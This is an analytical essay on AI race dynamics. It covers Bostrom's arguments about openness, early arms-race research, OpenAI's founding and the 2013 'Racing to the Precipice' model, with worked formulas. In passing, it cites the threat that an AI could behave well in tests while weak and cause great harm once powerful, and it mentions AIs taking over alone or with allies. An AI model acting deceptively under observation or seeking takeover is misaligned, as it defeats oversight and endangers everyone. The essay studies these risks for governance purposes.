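Bostrom's main objection to openness was that it would shrink the leader's lead. Some laboratories are ahead partly because they know things the others don't. If all of them have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more developers will be close to the front when someone is about to build a superintelligence.

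In Bostrom's example, designing, installing and testing a control method takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a nine-month lead could do this and still be three months ahead. If openness had cut the lead to two months, the same work would leave the developer four months behind, and a less careful rival might finish first. The leader could still stop to do the work, but stopping would no longer achieve much, because the leader would give up the lead and perhaps any influence over what happens next.

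The example works only if the control work has to come last. Bostrom stressed that a solution might depend on the details of the system, so that nobody could complete it beforehand. If researchers could do most of the work in advance, a small lead would be enough.

The number of competitors matters as well as the size of the gap. Bostrom expected that a large enough group would contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. In an invented example where each team independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three teams, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

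A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with close rivals could not use it without falling behind. A developer or coalition that was well ahead could accept the slower speed for a while and look for a better method of control. If no better method existed, Bostrom thought the leader might use the time to arrange enough global coordination to stop anyone from ever launching the faster, more dangerous kind. That would be a lot to achieve during a temporary lead, and it would give the leader the sort of power that OpenAI's founders did not want Google to have.

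Alexander had reached a similar conclusion by assuming a hard takeoff. Bostrom's argument also works with a somewhat slower one, but only if coming first still brings lasting influence. If a careful developer that arrived six months late could still correct the winner's mistakes, losing the lead would matter much less.

### The case for having many developers

Bostrom accepted Musk's main point that closer competition would make it less likely that one developer could keep the benefits of AI to itself, and he called this effect attractive. In a note, he suggested why a self-interested person might welcome a close race. A future civilisation's resources could be so vast that an individual would care a great deal about getting a share but hardly at all about its size. A race with many winners would make it more likely that any given person received something.

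However, he thought the political effects of a close race were bad overall for humanity's survival. Openness would make a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world with a single top-level decision-making body that can solve global disputes. A singleton could be a dictatorship or an arrangement through which many people shape the future together. Bostrom feared that a world without one would be vulnerable to technologies that make attack much cheaper than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that would devastate the natural environment, and nobody could afford to protect against it, each additional independent group with the technology would make a release more likely. He also worried about conscious digital workers. Their owners would have reason to keep copying them until each new one earned only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity, and any country that passed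 laws to protect them might lose the business to other countries.

He then considered Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. He argued that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will serve people. Competition among many *Homo sapiens* did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Openness might also make the AIs too similar to check one another, because laboratories that use the same published code may build systems with the same flaw, which could all fail together. And if having several equally strong AIs did help, a single developer could balance them more easily than many rivals could.

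Bostrom described conditions under which Altman's plan might succeed. The AIs would need to have different goals, be too weak to take over alone or with allies, and compete for human customers as companies do. He doubted that this would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. Otherwise, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, each hoping to join the winning side.

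### Who benefits when everyone has the algorithms

Bostrom thought that publishing algorithms could give large companies and governments more power. When everybody has the algorithms, computing power becomes more important. People with money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. Algorithmic breakthroughs are less predictable, and one small laboratory might make one by luck. Someone might therefore favour openness if they would rather leave AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens than to whichever laboratory got lucky.

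But openness also removes an advantage of size. In complete secrecy, a developer has to make every discovery itself, which is very hard for a small team. If everybody publishes, a small team can build on the published ideas and may need to add only the last one.

Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a steady rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher therefore has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a given idea within *y* years, and *p*^*k* of finding all *k*. A group of *n* researchers works *n* times as fast, so its probability of finding a given idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and of finding all *k* is *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

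Suppose that *ry* is 0.1 and that the group has ten members. Then *p* is about 0.095 and *q* is about 0.632.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Chance for a group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |

If one idea is missing, ten people have a 63% chance of finding it whether they work separately or as a group. If three are missing, the group has a 25% chance of finding them all, but if the ten work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is less than 1%.

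The effect is clearer with more people, such as when a company of ten competes with a hundred people who each work alone. If nobody shares anything and three ideas are missing, the company is about three times as likely to succeed as the hundred put together. If everyone has published so much that only one idea is missing, the hundred together are ten times as likely as the company to find it first. Openness is meant to prevent a small group from taking control of AI, but in that situation it makes this outcome more likely.

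The model doesn't account for how ideas build on one another and differ in difficulty, or for the effort large teams waste on coordination. More importantly, it leaves out computing power. Bostrom applied the result only to cases in which enough computing power is already available for whoever has the last idea to use it. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to critics of open-source AI that discusses Alexander's essay, expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If so, a lone researcher with the final idea could not use it, and openness would favour whoever owned the computers. Bostrom didn't know whether hardware or ideas would be scarce, so he left open whether existing powers would gain or lose.

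### Outside scrutiny and the promise to share

Openness also lets outsiders take part. Bostrom noted that this doesn't obviously help safety, because outsiders who can see a system can make it more powerful as well as safer, but he offered two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get constant feedback on how well a system performs, so they can fool themselves more easily about whether it is safe than about whether it works, and independent criticism is therefore more useful on safety. Outsiders are also less likely to profit from a more powerful system, and may be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone.

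The second reason would not apply to a laboratory that cared about safety far more than the outsiders did. Bostrom added that most groups probably think they are exceptionally altruistic, whether or not they are, so this exception could easily become an excuse for secrecy.

If laboratories are open about what their systems can do, society gets more time to prepare, and governments can see when they might need to intervene or even nationalise a project. But, as Bostrom mentioned in a note, FHI's 2013 race model had suggested that such information could make developers take more risks. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that information about rivals' capabilities can lower the risk if countries discover that they are far apart, or raise it if they discover that they are close.

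Bostrom's most hopeful argument is that if developers commit themselves to openness in a way they cannot easily reverse, each can expect to benefit from advanced AI even if another builds it first. They then have less reason to put speed before safety and more reason to cooperate. But the commitment would also make the race closer, increasing the pressure from rivals, and Bostrom didn't estimate which effect would be larger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later gave a mathematical analysis of a narrower commitment, in which companies agree in advance to share exceptional profits from AI.

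### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much else, and he wanted developers to let outside researchers work on safety. He also generally welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance, because it would help projects whose aims many people could support, and because rivals who trusted one another would feel less pressure to compromise on safety. He was undecided on openness about capabilities, and on whether developers should tell the public or only selected experts.

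Bostrom thought the effect of openness about science and source code depended on timing. If dangerous AI was still far off, anything a laboratory published in 2016 would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. A laboratory could therefore publish early for the near-term benefits and become secretive later, without making the final stage more competitive. Hoffman was selective when he referred readers of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* to Bostrom's paper for more on how sharing might be extremely harmful, because Bostrom thought that openness in the early stages might do little harm.

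Sutskever had described the same plan to Musk in January. Bostrom, writing about openness in general, pointed out that such a plan is weak because a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share advanced AI. Its openness therefore offers no protection against monopoly, and that protection was the main reason Musk and Altman had given in public for being open. Bostrom added in a note that starting open might also be a mistake if moving from secrecy to openness is easier than the reverse.

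He ended with ways to give competitors a stake in one another's success. They could own shares in each other, run joint research projects, pledge to collaborate, or endorse the principle that people should develop advanced AI only for the common good. A trusted neutral organisation might monitor their progress and help settle disputes. He made these suggestions briefly and did not explain how to negotiate or enforce them. Nearly a decade later, he returned to shared ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), which proposed that people worldwide should be able to hold shares in the companies that develop AGI.

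The journal version of Bostrom's paper opens with a short list of policy implications, in which he favours partial openness. He says outsiders should be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. This is much more open than the complete secrecy one might infer from the argument about pausing.

### Where the argument depends on assumptions

The argument about pausing shows that a developer with a lead can wait, but not that it will. The value of the lead therefore depends on who has it, and OpenAI's founders disagreed with much of the AI-risk community about who should have it.

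Bostrom also treated a close rival as a fixed threat that would take the lead if the front-runner stopped. Real rivals may respond to each other, especially if a disaster would harm them both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms may race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace, which supports openness about capabilities. The 2026 summary also includes a result closer to Bostrom's view, that an industry divided among more firms spends more of its resources on speed.

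Sharing can help prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading country shares some discoveries and the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Both keep to the bargain out of self-interest, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between them. Bostrom instead considered releasing knowledge to everyone, which leaves the leader with nothing to bargain with.

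A large gap between competitors is not always safer. Using a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a country that is behind often avoids a risky technology until it catches up, which fits Bostrom's concern. But it also found that the danger can fall as the gap closes if the two sides are very hostile. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. A simplified game is weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests a possibility Bostrom left out, that openness may make the others less desperate while also making the leader less able to wait.

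Bostrom mostly took the level of openness as given and asked how it would affect the race, but the race can also affect openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites his paper, warns that racing is likely to make developers more secretive. If that is right, laboratories would have the strongest reason to stop publishing when they were closest together, and openness might do less to make the final stage of a race closer than Bostrom feared.

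## The view that fear of a race came first and produced both OpenAI and the research

Writers in the AI-risk community were describing AI races six years before OpenAI existed. Funders had also committed money to research on AI policy before the launch, some of it Musk's. So much AI governance research was already under way that it is hard to credit the launch with starting it. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI and the research both came from a belief that somebody would eventually build very powerful AI, and that it would matter enormously who got there first and how careful they were.

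### Arms races between governments

The earliest of this work compared AI with nuclear weapons. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a dispute over whether governments should slow AI research. The dispute arose from fear of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems so quickly that people have no time to deliberate. Some authors wanted regulation to gain time to make the machines safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some of them pointed to failures to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how similar the two cases were.

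Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described how such a race might go. Their main worry was an intelligence explosion. If it sped up all research, a country a few months behind could find itself many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. They worried less about AI weapons such as drones, because a country slightly behind in drones can still protect itself with nuclear missiles. A lead of a few months is easy to imagine. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed four years even with spies inside the American project.

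Shulman and Armstrong thought that merely developing advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous mostly when used. An AI might behave well in tests while it was weak and do great harm once it had more power. An accident would threaten everyone, but the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner, so each government would have reason to accept more risk than was good for the world. The governments most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would tend to take the lead. Alexander applied the same idea to a person, Dr. Amoral, instead of a government.

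This gave countries a stronger reason to sign a treaty on AI than on nuclear weapons, but the AI treaty would be harder to enforce. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, rather than the rare materials and large, specialised equipment needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every country that signed. A country that cheated and won might also be strong enough to ignore any punishment. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help, if they gave some powers enough of an advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone else. They had also built a simple mathematical model in which the risk of disaster depended partly on the number of competitors, and with Bostrom they produced the race model that FHI published in 2013.

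This work already contains most of what people later said about races, including the link between haste and accidents and the difficulty of checking that rivals keep their promises, but the competitors in it are governments. A reader who commented on the 2011 summary asked whether a race between companies also deserved attention. Some people who did mention companies expected them to drop out. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that refers to Shulman's 2009 paper, predicts that the US military will at some point confiscate an AI project from Google or Goldman Sachs, if it is not already secretly ahead of them.

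Openness came up only in passing. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor as head of MIRI, listed strategic questions, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and which open problems were safe to discuss, since research on AI risk might itself reveal something dangerous. The second question is about what researchers worried about AI should say in public, not whether a company should publish its algorithms, although the same reasoning applies to both.

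### Races in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought the subject to a much larger audience in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, which has a passage on what he called the race dynamic. He modelled each team's performance as its ability plus luck, minus a penalty for its precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, part of a weekly LessWrong reading group on the book, summarised the passage in March 2015.

The reading group's organiser noticed a problem with this. If precautions had only drawbacks for the team taking them, nobody would take any, with or without competitors. But the winner has to live with the result, and a team that takes no precautions may win control of a world that is worth nothing. Competition should therefore lead teams to take too few precautions, but usually still some.

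Bostrom's remedy was collaboration, which he expected to slow progress, make developers more willing to share ideas about safety, and spread the benefits more fairly. Agreement would be easiest early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most, but at that stage few people would take the project seriously enough to negotiate. He therefore proposed something modest for the time being, the common good principle, which he recommended again in his 2016 paper. OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting humanity as a whole comes close to this principle. The wording is too ordinary to prove that the founders borrowed it, but they knew the book. MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, written in July 2015, named Musk and Altman among the people who readily cited it as a guide.

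Readers of the book were also planning research. The organiser suggested building other models of competitive AI development and finding out which situations lead to arms races. A January workshop on futures with several powerful AI developers or systems had produced project ideas, which appear in AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*. One of the list's three sections covers safety in such a future.

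Miles Brundage, whom FHI would hire in 2016, made the most telling contribution to the reading group, nine months before OpenAI's launch. He wrote that arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy and that "AI is already in one". Firms competing for customers could cause a race, as could governments seeking military technology, and he wanted more research on how these pressures combine. He also doubted that Bostrom's simple model fitted reality well, because customers might reward careful companies, and because safety and ability might go together in machines that work closely with people.

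### Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought the AI-risk community together with leading AI researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), all three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were on its panel. Sutskever also attended, and eleven months later he and Musk were among those who launched OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind.

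MIRI considered the conference a turning point. The attendee who wrote its July report had expected to argue about whether superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found that people quickly agreed hard problems lay ahead and wanted to work on them together. This is the best candidate for the "nascent spirit of cooperation" that Yudkowsky later accused OpenAI of destroying. The mood had changed, and people agreed that research was needed, but there is no sign that they agreed on who should build advanced AI, or how fast.

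There was also no session on competition between developers. The other sessions covered the economy, the law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. Guests may well have discussed rivalry during the long breaks on the beach, but the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The released slides give another reason for the new mood. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that a panel of AI researchers had seen no great urgency in 2008 and 2009. Many had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating, and above all because machine perception was finally starting to work.

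FLI's open letter followed. Musk said he was making his $10 million donation because leading AI researchers thought safety was important and he agreed, and he did not mention a race.

### The grants of July 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million of Musk's money in its first grant competition. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI expected roughly half to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education. It also invited proposals for an AI policy research centre, which would work out what kinds of policy were worth studying, from global rules to guidelines for a single industry, and then which were best. FLI suggested judging policies partly by whether compliance could be verified and enforced, and by whether they would hold back useful technology. Shulman and Armstrong had raised the same problems of verification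 and enforcement, but FLI did not connect them with a race.

Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that on 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The teams were to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to Musk's contribution because it thought there were more good proposals than his money could cover. The projects ranged from teaching machines human preferences to keeping autonomous weapons under human control.

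The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom said that Musk had "characteristically" decided to do something about AI while others talked. OpenAI almost certainly did not inspire the centre, because full proposals were due on 17 May and Altman's first known email to Musk about starting a laboratory is dated 25 May.

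But the centre was not obviously about races. Its abstract on the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) does not contain the word "race". Bostrom's group proposed to develop policies for governments and industry leaders that would reduce the long-term risks of AI. They saw danger in "unregulated and unconstrained" development, both from "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments and from the power of the technology itself. They noted that policy on nuclear fission had often come after the technology. They wanted safety strategies in place before superintelligence became possible, because the strategies might take decades to implement.

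A short abstract can leave out topics that the full proposal covers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, listed the centre's output and said that Bostrom's paper on openness covered areas "identified in the grant application", including race dynamics and the choice between one dominant power and several. If that is accurate, the group had promised by May 2015 to study races. This is weaker evidence than the application itself would be, because grant holders have a reason to describe whatever they wrote as what they promised to write. But it fits what MIRI wrote in July 2015, that it expected the centre to focus on the geopolitical challenges of powerful AI.

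The word "race" can also mislead. On the day of the awards, or soon after, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in an interview published in Carrier Management (2015) that there was a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He meant a race that everyone could help wisdom to win, not a race between rival laboratories.

### The autumn before the launch

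More support came in the last weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In October, Dewey (2015), in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, named strategy as one of the three areas, alongside foreseeing what superintelligent AI might be like and designing safe systems. On 4 December, a week before the launch, the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge would host with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners. The grant came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and was about ten times what Oxford and Cambridge had received from FLI. Musk had no part in it, so funding for the research did not depend on him alone. The new centre's subject was very broad, however, covering both the opportunities and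 the challenges that AI might bring to humanity.

Five days later, and two days before OpenAI's public launch, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* (Sandberg, 2015) advertised three posts at the new strategy centre. One was for work on the control problem. The AI policy fellow would identify risks and analyse policy options, and the AI strategy fellow would study technologies that might affect the development of AI. The advertisement did not mention races or openness.

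By 11 December 2015, there were two funded centres and some vacancies. Even if OpenAI had never been founded, people would have been paid to study AI policy in 2016.

### What the founders wrote

This view also holds that OpenAI's founders acted on the same fear. The best evidence is Altman's writing in 2015, which shows that he was considering rules for AI developers before he decided to become a developer himself.

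In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate it. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", since what happened with the first such system seemed very important. He wanted companies to show regulators from time to time what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. He also proposed that, past a certain point, developers should use only computers cut off from any network and let outsiders review parts of their code. He thought American companies were far enough ahead to bear a little regulation, though some people feared it would let another country get there first. He thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and, "especially", Amodei for reading drafts. Dataconomy's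 *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the call for regulation to the first week of March.

By 25 May Altman had a different plan. In a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

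A month later Altman sent a fuller proposal. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest kind of future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". He suggested that he and Musk govern it with Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Altman and Musk had also been planning an open letter on regulation, which Altman now proposed to hold back until the laboratory was running. Musk agreed to everything that night.

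The November emails show how hard it was to start a competitor without joining a race. On November 22, Brockman told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and make people talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk replied that he liked the draft announcement but wanted a larger funding figure, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless compared with Google's and Facebook's spending.

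This evidence shows that the founders feared the wrong developer building advanced AI first, but not that they feared a race in the full sense. Altman saw a new competitor as part of the solution, whereas Shulman and Armstrong had treated the number of competitors as a source of risk. They shared the premise that the first advanced AI could determine a great deal about the future. That premise links OpenAI to the research, but both probably came from a broader worry about superintelligence. Fear of a race was one part of that worry, and Musk did not mention a race when he gave the grant money.

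### What the launch may still have changed

All of these dates are consistent with the view that OpenAI's launch prompted the research. The launch could have determined which questions the new staff took up first, since funding and job titles do not dictate what a researcher works on in a given month, and the centre's brief was broad enough to cover autonomous weapons, surveillance, forecasting and much else.

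The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* gives some support to this. Its main account of the year's strategy work is headed "Openness, policy, and strategy". Bostrom finished his paper on openness in April, seven months after the FLI grants were due to start. Brundage, the centre's new policy fellow, developed a game-theoretic model of openness and was turning it into a computer simulation. Yet openness does not appear in the centre's abstract, the job advertisement, or the areas that Kumar said the application had identified. The centre had planned to study how powerful AI might develop and how to govern it, and in its first full year two of its researchers worked on how much developers should share.

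The rest of the year's output looks more like a continuation of earlier work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, drafted a study of what AI researchers could learn from the development of the atomic bomb, which Shulman had used as his starting comparison in 2009. Ord also presented early work suggesting that rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid the most dangerous kind of race. Bostrom, Carrick Flynn of FHI and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a paper on what good AI policy should achieve. Dafoe and Flynn also set up a research group on the global politics of AI, which had eleven members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year. Kumar described its subjects as geopolitical strategy, relations between great powers and international investment in AI. If OpenAI had set the centre's whole agenda, much more of this work would probably have been about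 laboratories.

Brundage's case shows the difference most clearly. In March 2015 he was already asking for research on competition between firms and between states, so his interest in races did not come from OpenAI. He took up openness only after the launch, but by then he had also started working for Bostrom, who had just written a paper on it. He might well have turned that paper into a formal model even if OpenAI had never caught his attention.

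## The 2013 model of a race and what it says about one more competitor

In October 2013, 26 months before OpenAI's launch, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI technical report giving a mathematical argument that a new laboratory could make its rivals less careful. Without naming any real laboratory, the report modelled several teams competing to build the first AI and calculated how much safety each would give up to win.

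Later authors often date the paper to 2016, when the printed journal issue came out, which makes it look like a response to OpenAI. According to MIRI, *AI & Society* had published it by July 2015. The journal abstract adds a sentence in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) said that if their results held up in more realistic models, they would point to ways of making AI safer. Other researchers have since built many such models, and some of the results hold up better than others.

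### The rules of the race

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect these odds, because only the first AI counts.

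*µ* measures how much skill matters compared with haste. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1. If *µ* is 10, that seldom changes who wins. If *µ* is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions, unless the strongest cuts back on precautions too.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

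They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Teams might reach it gradually, as one cuts its precautions slightly and the others respond by cutting theirs, until nobody would gain from another cut. The teams may all end up in more danger than any of them wanted.

### Why a crowded race is more dangerous

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. In this case all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

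Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so taking the win from a rival gains it *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

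*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, which equals 1 − *µ*/(*en*) when *µ* is less than *en*. Otherwise, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

Adding teams does not change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it reduces the expected harm to that team. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it is unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness, and it takes more risks. Bostrom argued in 2016 that a larger group is more likely to include somebody reckless. In the 2013 model, extra competition makes even identical, sensible teams less careful.

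### What changes when teams know more

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, strong teams can be more careful than weak ones. In equilibrium a team chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins. Averaging over the capabilities the winner might have gives the overall risk.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the leader and the runner-up matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gains by overtaking only when *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without losing. Extra teams add to the danger by making it likely that the top two are close in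 capability.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | When the formula applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | *µ* < *en* |
| | 0 | *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1 |
| | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) | *µ* ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *µ* < *e* |
| | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) | *µ* ≥ *e* |

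### From two teams to three

With full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1.5, the risk for two teams with no information is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. A third team raises it to 1 − 1.5/3, or 50%. If teams know only their own capability, adding the third team raises the risk from 1 − 3/6, or 50%, to 1 − 4.5/12, or 62.5%. If they know every team's capability, the risk rises from about 52% to about 63%.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
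|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 63% | 75% |

Treating the third team as OpenAI is only an illustration, and the values of *e* and *µ* are also arbitrary. If *µ* were 4 and nobody knew anything about capabilities, the teams would take no risk whether there were two or three of them. The direction of the change is therefore a more reliable result than its size.

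The size of the increase in risk also depends on how many developers were already racing. Somebody who thought DeepMind had no serious rival in 2015 would count OpenAI as the second team, not the third. In the model, a lone team takes every precaution because it has nobody to beat, so a rival would raise the risk from zero to between 25% and 52%. Somebody who thought Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others were already competing to build general AI would expect one more entrant to add much less risk. A sixth team adds five percentage points when teams don't know their own or each other's capability, and fewer than four when they know their own.

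OpenAI's founders could have replied that they meant to make losing less painful by sharing the benefits with everyone, which in the model would lower enmity, *e*. When teams have no information, only the product of *e* and *n* matters, so lowering *e* from 1 to two-thirds would exactly cancel the effect of adding a third team. Armstrong and colleagues listed ways to reduce enmity, including sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But every team would have to become less hostile, not only the newcomer.

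### When another team or more knowledge helps

An extra team can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only weak ones take risks, and the winner is weak only if all the teams are, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. At full enmity, however, a third team lowers the risk only when *µ* is above about 5, by which point the risk with two teams has already fallen to about 5%. At a *µ* of 10, a third team cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.7%.

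Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information usually adds to the danger. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether the next safest option is for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the level of enmity. At full enmity, it is safer if they know only their own. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the risk is about 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A leader that can see it is well ahead can take fewer risks, and a runner-up that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to gamble. If *µ* is 5 instead, the risk is 3% when each team knows only its own capability and about 10% when both are public.

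OpenAI had promised to publish something closer to its code than to a report of how capable it was. A team that reads a rival's code can catch up as well as learn how capable the rival is. Teams in the 2013 model can't catch up, because each team's capability is fixed before the race begins. The nearest equivalent to sharing code is a smaller *µ*, which means the teams differ less in skill. With three teams, full enmity and no information, lowering *µ* from 1.5 to 1 raises the risk from 50% to 67%. This matches Bostrom's later argument that openness brings competitors closer together.

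### Luck, and the losers' mistakes

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins, however small the lead, which makes small cuts in safety unusually tempting. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race between two countries and added a parameter for how decisive a lead is. When it is zero, the winner is random, so neither country sacrifices safety. As it grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, so the 2013 model describes an especially dangerous kind of race.

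The warning about information also becomes weaker. In a case with fairly high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6, and it was safer in less decisive races. At a decisiveness of about 6, a country that is ahead by 0.1, a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all precautions, has roughly a 65% chance of winning.

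Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961, it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Because the historical cases are ones that fit the model, they are more useful for illustrating its mechanism than for testing it.

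In the 2013 model, only the winning team can cause an accident. The danger is greater if the loser can cause one too. When both countries' tests are dangerous, each country's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to take them. At full enmity, when neither side knows its capability and the loser adds as much to the danger as the winner, both choose half as much safety as they do in the original model. This version may better describe several laboratories running powerful systems at the same time.

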